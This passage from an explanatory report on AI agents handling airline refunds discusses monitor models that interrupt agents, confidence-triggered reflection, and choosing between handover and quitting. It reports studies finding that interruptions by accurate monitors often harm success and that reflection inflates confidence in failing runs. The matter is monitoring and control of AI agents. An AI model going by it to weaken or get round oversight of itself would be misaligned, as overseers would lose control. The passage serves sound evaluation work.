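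Most of the gain came from reflection, which worked better when triggered by confidence than when used without a trigger. Part of the gain probably came from the extra samples, since voting alone achieved more than half of it. A trigger threshold of about 0.9 gave the best balance between success and computation. At 0.95, the agent rechecked trivial steps, which used much more computation for little benefit.

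Zhang, Choubey and colleagues found that reflection often raised the agent's confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, which they call delusional confirmation. An airline that lets the agent reflect until its confidence passes 0.97 therefore needs a separate correction for that confidence, fitted to runs in which the agent reflected.

### Why high risk does not show that intervening will help

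An operator might also have a second model watch the agent and interrupt when failure looks likely. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, showed that this can do great harm even when the second model predicts failure well. An interruption can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded. If the agent fails on a share f of tasks without interruptions, and interruptions rescue a share r of those failures and ruin a share d of the successes, then

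change in success rate = f × r − (1 − f) × d

Interrupting helps only if f is greater than d / (r + d).

The monitoring model predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The table compares each agent's success rate without intervention to its best result among four versions of the intervention.

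| Agent | HotpotQA: alone, interrupted | GAIA: alone, interrupted | ALFWorld: alone, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0%, 54.7% | 18.9%, 14.5% | 5.8%, 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3%, 70.3% | 34.4%, 31.1% | 14.7%, 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0%, 38.5% | 46.7%, 16.7% | 16.1%, 16.6% |

Interruptions helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, and only Qwen's gain was clearly more than chance. MiniMax lost at least 25 percentage points on the other two benchmarks. Interruptions were 7.3 times as likely to make MiniMax fail a task it would have completed as to make it complete one it would have failed, so they would help only if it failed on more than 88% of tasks without them.

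Better predictions would not have solved the problem. On HotpotQA, Qwen succeeded 51% of the time when the monitoring model chose when to interrupt it, and 49% when the researchers interrupted it equally often at random steps. Even perfect predictions of failure would have added only 4 to 8 points across the three agents. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, after which the agent often abandoned an answer that was already right.

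Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without interruptions before deciding whether to interrupt the agent. Their 50-task pilot on ALFWorld correctly predicted that interruptions would help Qwen. But the agent succeeded on only about 11% of those tasks, so the estimate of how often interruptions ruin a success came from very few cases.

The formula also applies to reflection. On ALFWorld, the method of Zhang, Choubey and colleagues turned 14.3% of tasks from failure to success and 3.6% from success to failure. The paper describes these as shares of the failures and of the successes, but the difference between them matches the overall gain of 10.7 points only if both are shares of all tasks. This makes r about 39% and d about 6%. At these rates, reflection would help an agent that fails on more than about 13% of tasks, but would lower the success rate of one that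 fails on 7%. The rates would probably differ for a stronger agent, so the airline would have to measure them.

The threshold formula assumes that handing a case to a person or a stronger model is always worth the same amount. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of being right on each of two refunds, so acting loses $10 on average in both. In the first, it has misread a date that any employee would read correctly, and a handover is worth $4. In the second, the doctor's letter is ambiguous and employees are also right only 90% of the time, so a handover loses $14 once their time is included. The airline should hand over only the first, even though the risk is the same in both.

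The relevant quantity is the value of intervening:

value of intervening = expected result with the intervention − expected result without it

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs to the same point and compared what happened when the agent continued, handed over to an expert or quit. Among cases with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. No threshold on the risk score could separate these two groups, because they were mixed together across the whole range. Platt scaling lowered the expected calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

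The researchers then used the same information about each run to train a model that predicted the result of handing over, rather than the risk of failure. The average shortfall from the best possible choice dropped from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure −1 before costs.

That test used a perfect expert. In a live test on 300 new tasks, the researchers instead used GPT-5.4 as the expert and compared the risk threshold with a model that predicted the results of each option.

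| Rule | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when the risk of failure is high | 48% | 37% |
| Choose the option with the best predicted result | 35% | 45% |
| Hand over every task | 100% | 40% |

With the better rule, the agents completed more tasks with fewer handovers. However, their overall score was only 0.03 higher than if they had quit every task at the start, because each failure subtracted as much as each success added. The agents also ran on small models, and the advantage was much smaller on maths and factual questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer.

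Simulation is especially useful for estimating the value of intervening, because live records contain only the result of the option the airline chose. In a simulated workplace, the airline can pause a doubtful refund, copy the database and conversation, and try acting, asking and handing over from the same point. Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that trying the alternatives roughly doubled the resources needed to collect data, but in one test a quarter of the extra runs preserved 92% of the benefit. Handovers would be the expensive part for an airline, because real employees would have to decide those cases.
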